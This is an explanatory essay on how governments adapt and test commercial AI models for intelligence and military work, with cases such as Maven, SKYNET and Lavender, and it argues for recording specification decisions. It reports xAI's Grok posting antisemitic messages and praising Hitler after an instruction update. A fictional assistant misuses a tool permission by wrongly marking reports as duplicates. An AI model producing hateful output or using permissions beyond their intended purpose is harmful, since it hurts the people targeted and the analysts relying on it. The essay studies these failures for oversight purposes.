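# Disclosing How Government AI Systems Are Adapted and Tested for National Security

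## How a commercial AI model becomes a national security system

Governments now do part of their intelligence and military work with AI models they did not build. A commercial developer trains a general-purpose model, a defence or intelligence agency buys access to it, and the agency and its contractors adapt it to a task such as summarising intercepted messages, proposing targets or planning the movement of supplies. Adapting the model involves choices about goals, data, safeguards and pass marks. A mistaken choice can go unnoticed in the agency's own tests, because the people who write the tests often share the assumption behind it. Overseers (bodies with legal authority over the agency, such as congressional committees, inspectors general and courts) and independent reviewers (experts who work for neither the programme nor the vendor) can look for the mistake only if somebody has written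 the choice down and shows them the record. The debate about disclosure concerns what that record should contain and who should read it.

Many of these models are large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text how to answer written requests. The *base model* is the general-purpose model as its developer supplies it. *Customization* is any change that adapts a base model to a government use, with or without retraining.

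### The systems in use in 2026

The United States Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, runs two large systems that show how extensively it has adopted commercial AI. One is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives military personnel, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chat models for unclassified work. The department unveiled it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the department added Grok and ChatGPT Mil, which OpenAI offers for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

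Counts of the portal's users vary. In late September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number at 1.7 million, of whom about half a million use generative AI nearly every day, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. A day later, Graham (2026) reported a higher count in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Mazol may have been repeating an old count, since Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, had attributed the same figure to the head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) at the beginning of July.

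The Maven Smart System serves commanders and intelligence analysts. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 pilot in which Palantir, a data-analysis company, Google and other companies developed software to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) traces its expansion to phone location data, social media, radar and infrared sensors. The government owns the platform and Palantir develops it. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun. It also reports that Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's head, credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*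 (Terrill, 2026) gives officials' estimate that it processes some 6 million pages of text a day. All of these figures come from officials who favour the system, and none measures how well it works.

Commercial language models also run on classified networks. The War Department grades its cloud networks by Impact Level. Level 5 holds sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 holds information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Level 7 is above both. In May 2026, the department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would deploy their products at Levels 6 and 7. Until then it had relied on Anthropic's Claude, which it was abandoning after a dispute over limits on use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research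 and engineering, said that by September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors' models, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

### A fictional assistant that ranks reports

Most details of how these systems were developed are secret or commercially confidential, so a fictional example is used here to show the steps. Suppose a military intelligence centre receives 3,000 reports a day, including embassy cables, summaries of intercepted calls, notes on drone footage and tips from allied services. Its analysts can read about 300 of them closely. The centre buys a commercial language model and hires a contractor to adapt it into an assistant that reads each incoming report, scores its urgency from 0 to 100 and puts the highest-scoring reports at the top of the analysts'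 queue.

The report-ranking assistant proposes no strikes, but it still shapes decisions before any human makes them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways raise the same worry about decision-support systems in *AI Decision Support Systems*. In their illustration, analysts ask a system to identify and prioritise targets, and it returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. An analyst then picks a target, and the system generates strike options, which it revises when new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move. The report-ranking assistant's influence is perhaps harder to see. An analyst who doubts a recommended target can at least ask for the evidence, but if nobody opens a low-scored report, nobody will question its score.

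### Choosing the base model

The developer first decides what text to train the model on, which requests it should refuse, and which dangers to test for, usually without a particular agency in mind. The company records these decisions in its internal files and publishes some of them in a safety report released with the model, often called a "system card".

The agency's programme office, the team that holds the budget and manages the contract, then chooses among the models on offer. In July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork on these deals, many heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics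 to intelligence and "warfighting", and those prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the classified networks. All four agreements also provide for a two-way exchange of information, so a developer may stay involved well after the sale.

A contract leaves a lasting record, but the reasons for choosing one model over another may leave little. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, the CDAO's head said that flexible contracting and digital marketplaces had cut the selection of vendors "from months to single-digit days", and that short videos can replace lengthy written proposals on one marketplace. This speed helps a military that wants current technology, but it also leaves later reviewers with less to read. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, US Senator Warren (2026) asks the secretary of defense how the department decides which model to use for a particular purpose and what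 internal tests compare the accuracy of different providers' models. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both, a useful comparison that does not address accuracy.

### Configuration

Configuration changes what a model does without changing its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. The most common method is the system prompt, a set of written instructions that the software places before every request. Another is retrieval, in which the software looks up documents and adds them to the request so that the model can use text that was not in its training data. Filters may block certain questions or answers, and permissions determine which other programs the model can operate.

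Many people make these decisions. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the Gemini service on GenAI.mil checks its answers by default against stored Google search results, and that some service members feared this would compromise the integrity of their data. Somebody at Google or in the programme office chose that default for more than a million people. Users also make choices when they set up custom agents, which are assistants for particular tasks. Edwards counts over 100,000 of these agents on the portal.

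How often a model refuses requests is a more sensitive setting. The Intercept (2026) found in the contract files that the department had asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". The request does not show what OpenAI delivered. An engineer could try to reduce refusals through configuration, by rewriting the system prompt or removing a filter, or could retrain the model, which goes beyond configuration.

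In the fictional centre, the contractor writes a system prompt that tells the model to rank reports by how soon they point to an attack on friendly forces. The programme office adds a rule that sends any report scoring below 40 to an overflow folder, which the night shift does not open. These changes leave a page of text and one number in a settings file. An agency could hand over both in an afternoon if it has kept the earlier versions, but a reviewer could not learn from either why the threshold is 40.

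### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on chosen examples or rewards, and it changes the model's parameters. The centre's contractor collects 20,000 old reports and labels each one according to whether an analyst passed it to a commander within 24 hours. A training program runs the model on the reports, compares its answers with the labels and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to bring the answers closer to the labels. By the end, the model has learned a working definition of urgency that nobody wrote into the system prompt.

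The developer, the integrator or a data team inside the agency may do this work, and the programme office usually approves the plan. It leaves more files than configuration does: the examples, the instructions to the people who labelled them, the training settings and the new parameters. These files show what the label was, but a reviewer would still need someone to explain why the office considered it a good measure of urgency. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a system whose reward does not match its purpose could learn to favour easily confirmed, low-value targets over more important ones. They consider this failure plausible by analogy with experiments on frontier models, but report no military case.

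Outsiders cannot easily tell how much fine-tuning the Pentagon's current models have had. Vincent writes of "military-tuned" and "government-tuned" models, and the department described ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs". These phrases could describe a model with altered parameters or an ordinary commercial model with a new system prompt and a secure connection. The main features officials listed for ChatGPT Mil (chat, files, projects and custom assistants) require no retraining. Training on secret material is also difficult in practice, because the department cannot use commercial data centres for it, and it wants Congress to fund its own.

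### Integration with data and software

A model cannot receive intelligence reports until an integrator, which is Palantir in the case of Maven, connects it to the agency's databases, message systems and screens. Much of this work is routine, but it determines what the model receives and what the user sees. At the fictional centre, an old message system passes on only the first 2,000 characters of each report, so a warning at the end of a long report never reaches the assistant. The contractor also decides to show analysts a red, amber or green mark instead of the score. These decisions are recorded in software code and engineering tickets, where an overseer would not think to look unless somebody pointed them out.

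Military units then adapt the system to their own work. Harper reported that Stanley said at a conference in September that his office develops algorithms and pushes them out, and the operational community then reconstructs the process. The Marines, for instance, have replaced their manual procedure for filing situation reports with a Maven application, according to Terrill. Commanders and their staffs therefore help design the system. A commander who orders the night shift to read only the red reports has changed the system, just as an engineer could, and the only record of the change may be a line in a local standing order.

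### Verification, validation and approval

Testing has two purposes. *Verification* checks whether the system meets its specification. *Validation* checks whether the specification was right, so that the system does what its users need under the conditions of use. Suppose the centre's contract requires the assistant to agree with past analysts' decisions on 90% of a set of test reports. This is the acceptance threshold, the score at which the agency judges the system fit to use. The assistant reaches 94% and passes. Suppose also that past analysts habitually ignored reports from a small fishing port where weapons have recently begun to arrive. The assistant has learned to ignore the port too, and the test counts each omission as correct. The assistant has passed verification, but testers would need validation to find the error, for example by having experienced analysts read a sample of the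 reports that the assistant scored low, without knowing the scores.

The contractor and the programme office normally verify the system, and operational testers, who ideally do not answer to the programme, validate it under realistic conditions. Both activities are documented in a test plan and a test report. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its agency-wide efforts to test and evaluate major weapons systems, and they doubt that it can always obtain the data it needs to monitor a vendor's proprietary product.

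Before a system can run on a government network, it also needs an authority to operate, which is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk. ExecutiveGov reports that this approval can take up to 18 months. It probably produces more paperwork than any other step, and the department is now piloting AI agents to write parts of it. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was approved for GenAI.mil after months of security testing. But security approval and Impact Levels concern whether a system protects the data inside it. The fictional assistant could hold every clearance and still rank the reports from the port too low to be noticed, because nobody who granted the clearances had the job of checking its rankings. The commander who puts the assistant into daily use gives the last approval, generally based on a briefing about the earlier ones.

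### Updates

Commercial developers replace their models every few months, and an agency that wants to keep up must replace its own. Michael defended using several vendors by saying that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". Each replacement combines a new base model with prompts, filters and thresholds that were adjusted for the old one. The proper precaution is a regression test, which repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that worked has stopped working.

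The fictional centre receives a new model that reads foreign languages better and scores more cautiously, rating most reports about ten points lower than the previous model did. The order of the reports hardly changes, so a test of ranking alone detects no problem. But the cut-off is still 40, so hundreds more reports now go into the overflow folder each night. The programme office may have approved the new model as a routine software update, in which case the record of the change is a version number in a log. Maven underwent a much larger change in 2026, when one company's model was replaced with its competitors' models while Maven's users were fighting a war. Officials' public accounts of that change focus on how quickly it happened and how users liked the result.

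### The base model's safety report

The developer's system card is often the only detailed account of a model's behaviour that outsiders can read. It normally reports the developer's tests of the base model with the company's own safeguards in place. An agency may have loosened those safeguards, retrained the model, connected it to sources the developer is not cleared to see, and made its output part of a military procedure. Parts of the system card will still be accurate after these changes, but outsiders cannot tell which parts without a record of what changed.

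The Pentagon's contracts give it more direct access to the developers, who agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", The Intercept reported. But the contract language concerns the risks of the next generation of frontier models and their features, so these exercises also start from the developer's product rather than from an agency's adaptation of it. The arrangement rests on the claim that the laboratories are advanced forecasters of such risks, which Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, considers dubious and dangerous in its implications.

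The system card for the report-ranking assistant's base model might accurately show that the model refuses to help with nerve agents and summarises long documents well. But the developer wrote the card without seeing the 20,000 labelled reports, the message system that cuts off the ends of cables or the folder that the night shift does not open. An overseer could therefore read the whole card without learning whether a warning from the fishing port reaches an analyst.

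## Specification decisions and the policy choices inside them

A specification decision turns a stated purpose into something a system can compute, such as a label, a reward, a threshold or a test. The head of the fictional intelligence centre wanted analysts to read urgent reports first, so the contractor had to define "urgent" in terms a computer could use. It labelled a report urgent if an analyst had passed it to a commander within 24 hours, which was convenient because the centre already had the records. Defining urgent reports as those whose warnings later proved true would have put different reports at the top of the queue.

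A system can also fail for reasons unrelated to its specification. In a coding error, the program departs from what its designers intended, as when a programmer reverses a sign and the least urgent reports come first. A saboteur causes the failure deliberately, perhaps by mislabelling every report about one militia. Misuse means applying a working system to a purpose nobody approved, as when a manager uses the urgency scores to grade the embassies that sent the reports. A director who signs an order telling the night shift to disregard smuggling has adopted a bad policy openly, so others can object to it. When a specification decision is at fault, the code runs as designed, everyone involved may be acting in good faith, and no signed order mentions the choice, so code review, security vetting and access logs would all miss it.

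These categories can overlap. An engineer probably set the message system's 2,000-character limit to save bandwidth, and it did little harm while analysts could open the full text. Once the contractor connected the assistant, the limit determined what the assistant could recognise as a warning, so it became part of the specification without anyone deciding that it should. A saboteur could also use the specification to do harm, by proposing a plausible label he knew was bad.

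### What designers have to specify

Designers often cannot observe the outcome they want to predict, so they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but no one has a complete record of crimes, so the makers of sentencing tools predict a new arrest instead. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) point out in *Procurement as Policy* that arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who breaks the law, so a tool fitted to arrest records lets past policing influence future sentences. A better algorithm would not fix this, because it would only predict arrests more accurately. The rewards that engineers use in fine-tuning are also proxies.

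The choice of population determines whose behavior a system treats as normal. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture used a system to search food-stamp transactions for signs of fraud, and barred several groceries from the program based on the results. These groceries served mainly Muslim East African families. The signs included large purchases minutes apart and whole-dollar totals. But many of the customers had no car, shopped in groups of two or three, and ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than the pound, sometimes buying a whole goat to freeze. The designers had assumed that fraud looks the same in every community. A separate model for such shops might have avoided the mistake, but the department would then have had to defend sorting shops by their customers' origin. Mulligan and Bamberger reasonably treat the choice between one model and several as a policy question.

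Designers also choose which facts the system may consider and which examples it learns from. Unlike an analyst, who can take into account something odd they hear, a model can use only the kinds of data its designers gave it. Researchers who assessed the sentencing tool COMPAS for California's prison department found that its data there left out eight groups of inmates, including those with mental health classifications, and relied largely on what offenders said about themselves. The designers therefore had the least data about some of the people who probably needed the most help.

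The designers must then weigh misses against false alarms, and should base the alarm threshold (the score at which the system flags a case) on that judgment. Suppose that the report-ranking assistant's score divided by 100 is a reliable estimate of *p*, the probability that a report is urgent. Let *M* be the harm of missing an urgent report and *F* the harm of reading a routine one. The average harm is *p* × *M* from setting the report aside and (1 − *p*) × *F* from reading it. Reading is better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

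The programme office set its cut-off at 40. By this formula, 40 is correct only if missing a warning of an attack is one and a half times as bad as wasting a few minutes, a ratio that nobody at the centre would defend. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the cut-off should be 1. The office could reply that its analysts can read only 300 reports a day and that it chose 40 to fit the staff. That is a legitimate reason, but then the number of analysts, rather than any judgement about danger, determines which warnings go unread. If the director knew this, she might prefer to hire more analysts.

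Vendors often set such a number by default. Amazon sold its face-recognition software, Rekognition, with a default confidence threshold of 80%, although its documentation recommended 99% or above for many police uses. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union kept the default and compared photos of members of Congress with a database of people who had been arrested. The software wrongly matched 28 of the members, a disproportionate number of whom were African-American or Latino. A police department that never looked at the settings would have unknowingly adopted Amazon's trade-off.

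Even the type of model can carry assumptions about how its subject works. PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur, is based on a method that seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Unlike earthquake records, crime statistics depend on whether witnesses trust the police enough to report what they see.

### Policy made through purchasing

Mulligan and Bamberger argue that because governments buy the systems that contain policy of this kind, they make that policy without deliberation or record. When a US civilian agency sets policy by regulation, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that a court can examine. Contracts are exempt from that procedure. Procurement law protects other values, such as price, competition and fair bidding, and generally allows only losing bidders to challenge a purchase. A vendor's threshold can therefore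 take effect across an agency with no public explanation, and possibly without any official knowing it exists.

Their leading example is the use of gender in COMPAS, a tool that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. A Wisconsin court consulted its estimate when sentencing a man named Loomis, who appealed. The state said that COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment but compared each result with a "norming" group of the person's own gender, so a man and a woman who gave identical answers could receive different ratings. Wisconsin case law forbids using gender as a factor in sentencing, but the courts never established how the tool used it. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2017, the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, agreed that the use of gender raised a serious constitutional question. But he advised against hearing the case because it was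 unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender, and the justices declined it.

Either choice was defensible. A tool that ignores gender may overstate the risk that women pose if they reoffend less often than men with the same record, but using gender means rating people differently because of their sex, and greater accuracy is not by itself a sufficient legal reason for doing so. The vendor may have chosen well, but Mulligan and Bamberger looked for signs that Wisconsin had deliberated about this, found none, and concluded that the state had left the decision to the vendor. Wisconsin also had not tested the tool on its own population, although a report to the state had stressed the need to do so.

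For evidence that this is common, they cite Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one, Allegheny County, supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about how its developers had built it. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how to measure its success. These were state and local agencies, though, and a national security agency probably employs more people who can question a vendor. Rubenstein (2020), in *Federal Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to the federal government. He argues that it often adopts the policy choices of private designers when it buys their systems. He would require agencies to write a risk assessment before they acquire an AI service, while they can still choose a different one.

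### Which choices need review

An engineer might answer that most of this is ordinary engineering. Any machine-learning project involves thousands of choices, from file formats to the number of examples in each training batch. If officials had to justify all of them, the project would stop, and the overseers would receive more paperwork than they could read. The engineer could add that the centre's analysts never wrote down why they left a report unread, so it is unfair to hold the software to a higher standard.

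The point about analysts is weaker than the point about numbers, because thirty analysts have different habits and one may notice what another ignores, whereas a single model misses the same things on every shift. But the engineer is right that nobody can review everything, and Mulligan and Bamberger accept this. They would exempt many systems that only support management, such as software that monitors an agency's computer security. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* summarises their distinction as one between inward systems and systems that create public-facing policy. This distinction is of little use in intelligence work, where the report-ranking assistant serves only the centre's own staff but could still hide a warning of an attack.

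The court decisions behind their argument offer better tests. Judges have asked whether a decision limits what officials can do later, and whether it selects one of several ways to carry out a law that does not dictate the choice. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required "appropriate" fencing for dangerous animals, and an internal memorandum interpreted this as eight feet. The court held that the department could not set such a number so informally, because "appropriate" does not imply eight feet rather than seven. In another case, a court sent back a mine-safety decision because the agency had considered the alarms that carbon monoxide monitors might miss but ignored false alarms. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military functions from public rule-making, so these decisions do not bind a programme like the fictional centre's in the same way, but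 their reasoning still applies to a cut-off of 40.

A workable criterion is that a choice needs review if a reasonable alternative would substantially change whom or what the system flags, and if neither the law, the stated purpose nor a technical measurement can settle which alternative is right. A choice that affects only a few cases should also qualify if the consequences for those few are grave. The size of the training batch would not normally need review, since the contractor can try several sizes and keep the one that gives the most accurate results. The definition of "urgent" would need it. If the contractor replaced "passed to a commander within 24 hours" with "later proved true", many reports would move up or down the ranking, and an accuracy test could not settle which ranking was better, because accuracy would be measured against a different definition for each.

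The contractor can apply much of this criterion with little effort by running the assistant again with a different label or cut-off and counting the reports whose results change. But people test only the alternatives they think of. Nobody at the centre would have tried longer messages, because nobody there remembered the 2,000-character limit.

### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) made several of these choices in SKYNET, a programme that tried to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders among Pakistan's mobile phone users. *SKYNET*, an NSA presentation leaked by Edward Snowden, describes a search for people who used their phones in similar ways to known couriers. The proxy for being a courier was therefore having similar metadata, the records of where and when a phone connects and to which other phones. The population was about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan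 and had never left Pakistan and Afghanistan. This excluded any courier who had travelled to the Gulf.

Another leaked presentation, also headed *SKYNET*, lists some of the inputs: regular visits to places of interest, phones that received calls but rarely made them, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and phones that users often switched off. People with innocent reasons for secrecy or travel do these things too. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), the programme apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose reporting often took him to conflict areas. A journalist who interviews militants can match the proxy just by doing the job.

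The agency's analysts had only seven examples of known couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM identity. They trained a program on six pairs, checked whether it could pick out the seventh from a random sample of Pakistani phones, and repeated this for each pair. They assumed that everyone in the random sample was innocent. Their initial method, which scored each phone by its distance from the average courier, wrongly flagged 20% of the sample when they set the threshold to catch half of the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, reduced this false-alarm rate to 0.18%.

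To obtain more examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that showed "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these to the training data, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%, with the program still missing half of the couriers. But the analysts had chosen the new examples partly by travel pattern, so the program may have become better at finding people who travelled in those ways rather than couriers. Its ranking score, which is higher when known couriers appear nearer the top of its list, dropped from about 1/10 to 1/14. The closing slide shows the 0.008% false-alarm rate beside a ranking score of about 1/10, although no single version of the program had achieved both.

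Even these low false-alarm rates produce many false alarms across 55 million phones. At 0.18%, the program would flag about 99,000 innocent people's phones, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also calculated. At 0.008%, it would flag 4,400. The chance that a flagged person is a courier depends on the base rate, the share of the population who really are couriers. The slides give no estimate of it, so the table below uses two assumed figures. In each case the program catches half of the couriers.

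| False-alarm rate | Assumed couriers | Couriers flagged | Innocent phones flagged | Chance that a flagged phone is a courier's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 100 | 50 | 99,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.18% | 1,000 | 500 | 99,000 | about 1 in 200 |
| 0.008% | 100 | 50 | 4,400 | about 1 in 90 |
| 0.008% | 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | about 1 in 10 |

If there were 100 couriers, the agency would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 1.1 million for half the phones on its list to belong to couriers. A test on 100,000 random phones, the size of the agency's sample, could not show that a program had reached that rate. The miss rate is even less certain. Finding three or four of seven held-out phones is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

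Several outside specialists criticised the experiment when the slides drew attention in 2016. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the program, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise was milder, saying in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* that so few training examples can make results look better than they are.

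The agency did not have to act on every phone above the threshold, however, and the programme included a step in which analysts sifted the results. When the analysts ran the program on all 55 million, the NSA was already monitoring six of the 100 top-ranked numbers, compared with an expected 0.13 in a random 100. The program had clearly learned something. It is harder to say whether it had learned to find couriers, because the agency had chosen which numbers to monitor based on its earlier suspicions, and the other 94 could have been undiscovered couriers or people like Zaidan. The analysts wrote only that the result was "hopefully indicative" of good performance in real use. The slides describe preliminary findings and do not establish that anyone died because of a SKYNET score, so the headlines about thousands of deaths are speculative.

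Under the criterion above, the choice to miss half of the couriers was a policy decision. A lower threshold would have caught more couriers but put more innocent people under suspicion, and no measurement could determine how many innocent suspects were acceptable. According to the slide that reports the result, the program does well "if we're allowed to miss half of them", but the slide doesn't name who would give that permission.

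### Lavender

The evidence on Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used to select people in Gaza as targets, comes mainly from anonymous testimony. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. In their account, the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it learned from data on known members and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

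The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives it could attack, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. UPI (2024) reported that an army spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Both sides therefore accept that Lavender exists and is connected with targeting, but they disagree about whether it predicts who is an operative and whether analysts check each target independently.

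The evidence against the army's denial on prediction is fairly strong. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, and that humans make the final decisions. Three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post, in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or frequently changing address or phone number, could raise a person's Lavender score. Both newsrooms relied on anonymous sources, who may overlap. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the army's systems.

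If the officers' account is right, one of the most important choices was how to define "Hamas operative" in the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team told +972 Magazine that the team used the term loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. The program would therefore learn to treat the phone habits of civilian officials as signs of militancy. Commanders also reportedly adopted a policy of making every member of the armed wing a target, whatever his rank. A lawyer or a minister could have argued with that policy, but doing so would not have revealed whom the team had counted as members in the training data.

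The threshold reportedly changed as well. One senior officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked depended on how broadly the army defined an operative at the time. When the definition was broader, he said, the machine marked police officers and civil defence personnel. In the fictional centre, by contrast, the cut-off stayed at 40 long enough for a reviewer to ask about it.

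According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90% to be correct. This 90% describes the people on the list, while SKYNET's rates describe the people in the population, so the figures are not comparable. If one in ten of the 37,000 was a mistake, the list contained 3,700 wrong names, or about 0.16% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. That is nearly the same as SKYNET's false-alarm rate of 0.18%. The lists differ so much in quality because members of Hamas were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

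The 90% figure also applies only to the threshold and definition in force when the staff drew the sample. Names added later at a lower threshold would normally include a larger share of mistakes. +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the remaining 10% as people outside the armed wing. A police officer could count as correct under the first description and as an error under the second.

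How much harm these errors caused depends on how thoroughly people checked the names, which is disputed. One officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just enough to confirm that it was a man. People familiar with the work told the Washington Post that vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Two of them said that the army had cut the requirement from two pieces of human intelligence to one, and a soldier said that some units attacked without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. If analysts examined every name independently, as the IDF says its directives require, most of the wrong names would only have wasted their time, but if they checked only for a male voice, the system's mistakes about men led directly to strikes on those men's homes.

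## Customization without retraining

Lavender's threshold reportedly changed with the army's need for targets, and changing it did not require retraining the system. Agencies can also configure a commercial model without retraining it, for instance by changing its system prompt or how its results appear on a screen. Such a change may take minutes, so a programme office can easily treat it as routine. But each setting rests on an assumption about the model or its users, and the system may seem to work well even when that assumption is wrong.

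### Standing instructions

A language model receives the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the user's request as one long text, and bases its reply on all of it. Instructions in the system prompt therefore only make some replies more likely than others, whereas ordinary software, such as the code that sends low-scoring reports to the overflow folder, applies its rules every time.

Whoever writes an instruction assumes that the model will apply it as intended to untested cases. The fictional centre's contractor tries the prompt about imminent attacks on twenty old reports, most of which mention a planned attack, and the ranking looks sensible. But a report that crates are arriving at a fishing port at night gets a low score because it points to no particular attack. Later, a supervisor who is tired of alarmist summaries adds the line "Do not speculate". She checks only the summaries,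 which improve. The model now also gives lower scores to hedged reports, which include most early warnings.

Something similar happened in public to Grok, xAI's model, which answers users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Four days later, xAI apologised on X and blamed an update to the software that supplies the account's instructions, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours. According to xAI, it had unexpectedly restored old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, to be engaging and not to be afraid of offending people. As a result, Grok echoed extremist views in conversations where it should have declined to respond.

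The lines that xAI blamed did not mention Jews or Hitler, and its engineers had to run experiments to identify them. A reviewer who had read the instructions beforehand might well have approved them, so reviewers need test results as well as the text. The explanation comes from xAI itself and may understate the model's role, since instructions can only bring out behaviour that a model is already capable of. The episode involved Grok's public account rather than a government version, and xAI found the problem within a day because millions of people could see the replies. Far fewer people would see a model's replies on a classified network, and a subtler change, such as a more confident tone in summaries, might go unnoticed.

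### Retrieval from agency documents

Retrieval software usually splits documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a request arrives, the software picks out the few passages closest in meaning to the request. The designers assume that the collection is complete and up to date, and that the passage the model needs will be among those few.

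Suppose the centre connects its assistant to an archive of past assessments. When the report about the crates arrives, the closest passage comes from a six-year-old assessment that describes the port as a minor fishing harbour of no military interest, so the model lowers the report's score. An allied service has written a newer and more worrying note, but the assistant's account lacks permission to open it, so the software silently leaves it out. The summary cites the old assessment accurately, and an analyst who checked the citation would probably trust the summary more. Somebody would have to search the archive for what the software had missed to discover the mistake, which is the work the centre bought the assistant to avoid.

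### Tool permissions

A model that can only write text needs a person to act on what it writes. If engineers let it operate other programs, it can search databases, send messages and change files itself. GenAI.mil still seems to limit this. In September an official complained to Vincent that the portal's models could not work inside an email inbox, and that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. Complaints like this are a good reason for the department to grant more permissions.

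The designers assume that the model will use each permission only for the purpose they intended. The fictional centre lets its assistant mark duplicate reports as read because allied services often forward the same cable. When three sources describe crates at the port in nearly identical words, the assistant marks two of the reports as read, although each of the three describes a separate delivery. The mistake is hard to notice in the activity log, which lists hundreds of duplicates that day.

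Anthropic raised a related concern during its negotiations with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company believed that using Claude for mass surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Giving a model permission to search a database of intercepted calls does not by itself limit whom it searches for.

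### How the system shows its confidence

The threshold formula in the previous section treated the assistant's score, divided by 100, as a reliable probability. But a language model produces a score the same way it produces any other text, so there is no guarantee that 80% of the reports scored at 80 are urgent. Engineers can check the scores' *calibration* by collecting many reports that scored about 80 and counting how many turned out to be urgent. Without this check, analysts have to guess what a score means, and those at the fictional centre see only a red, amber or green mark.

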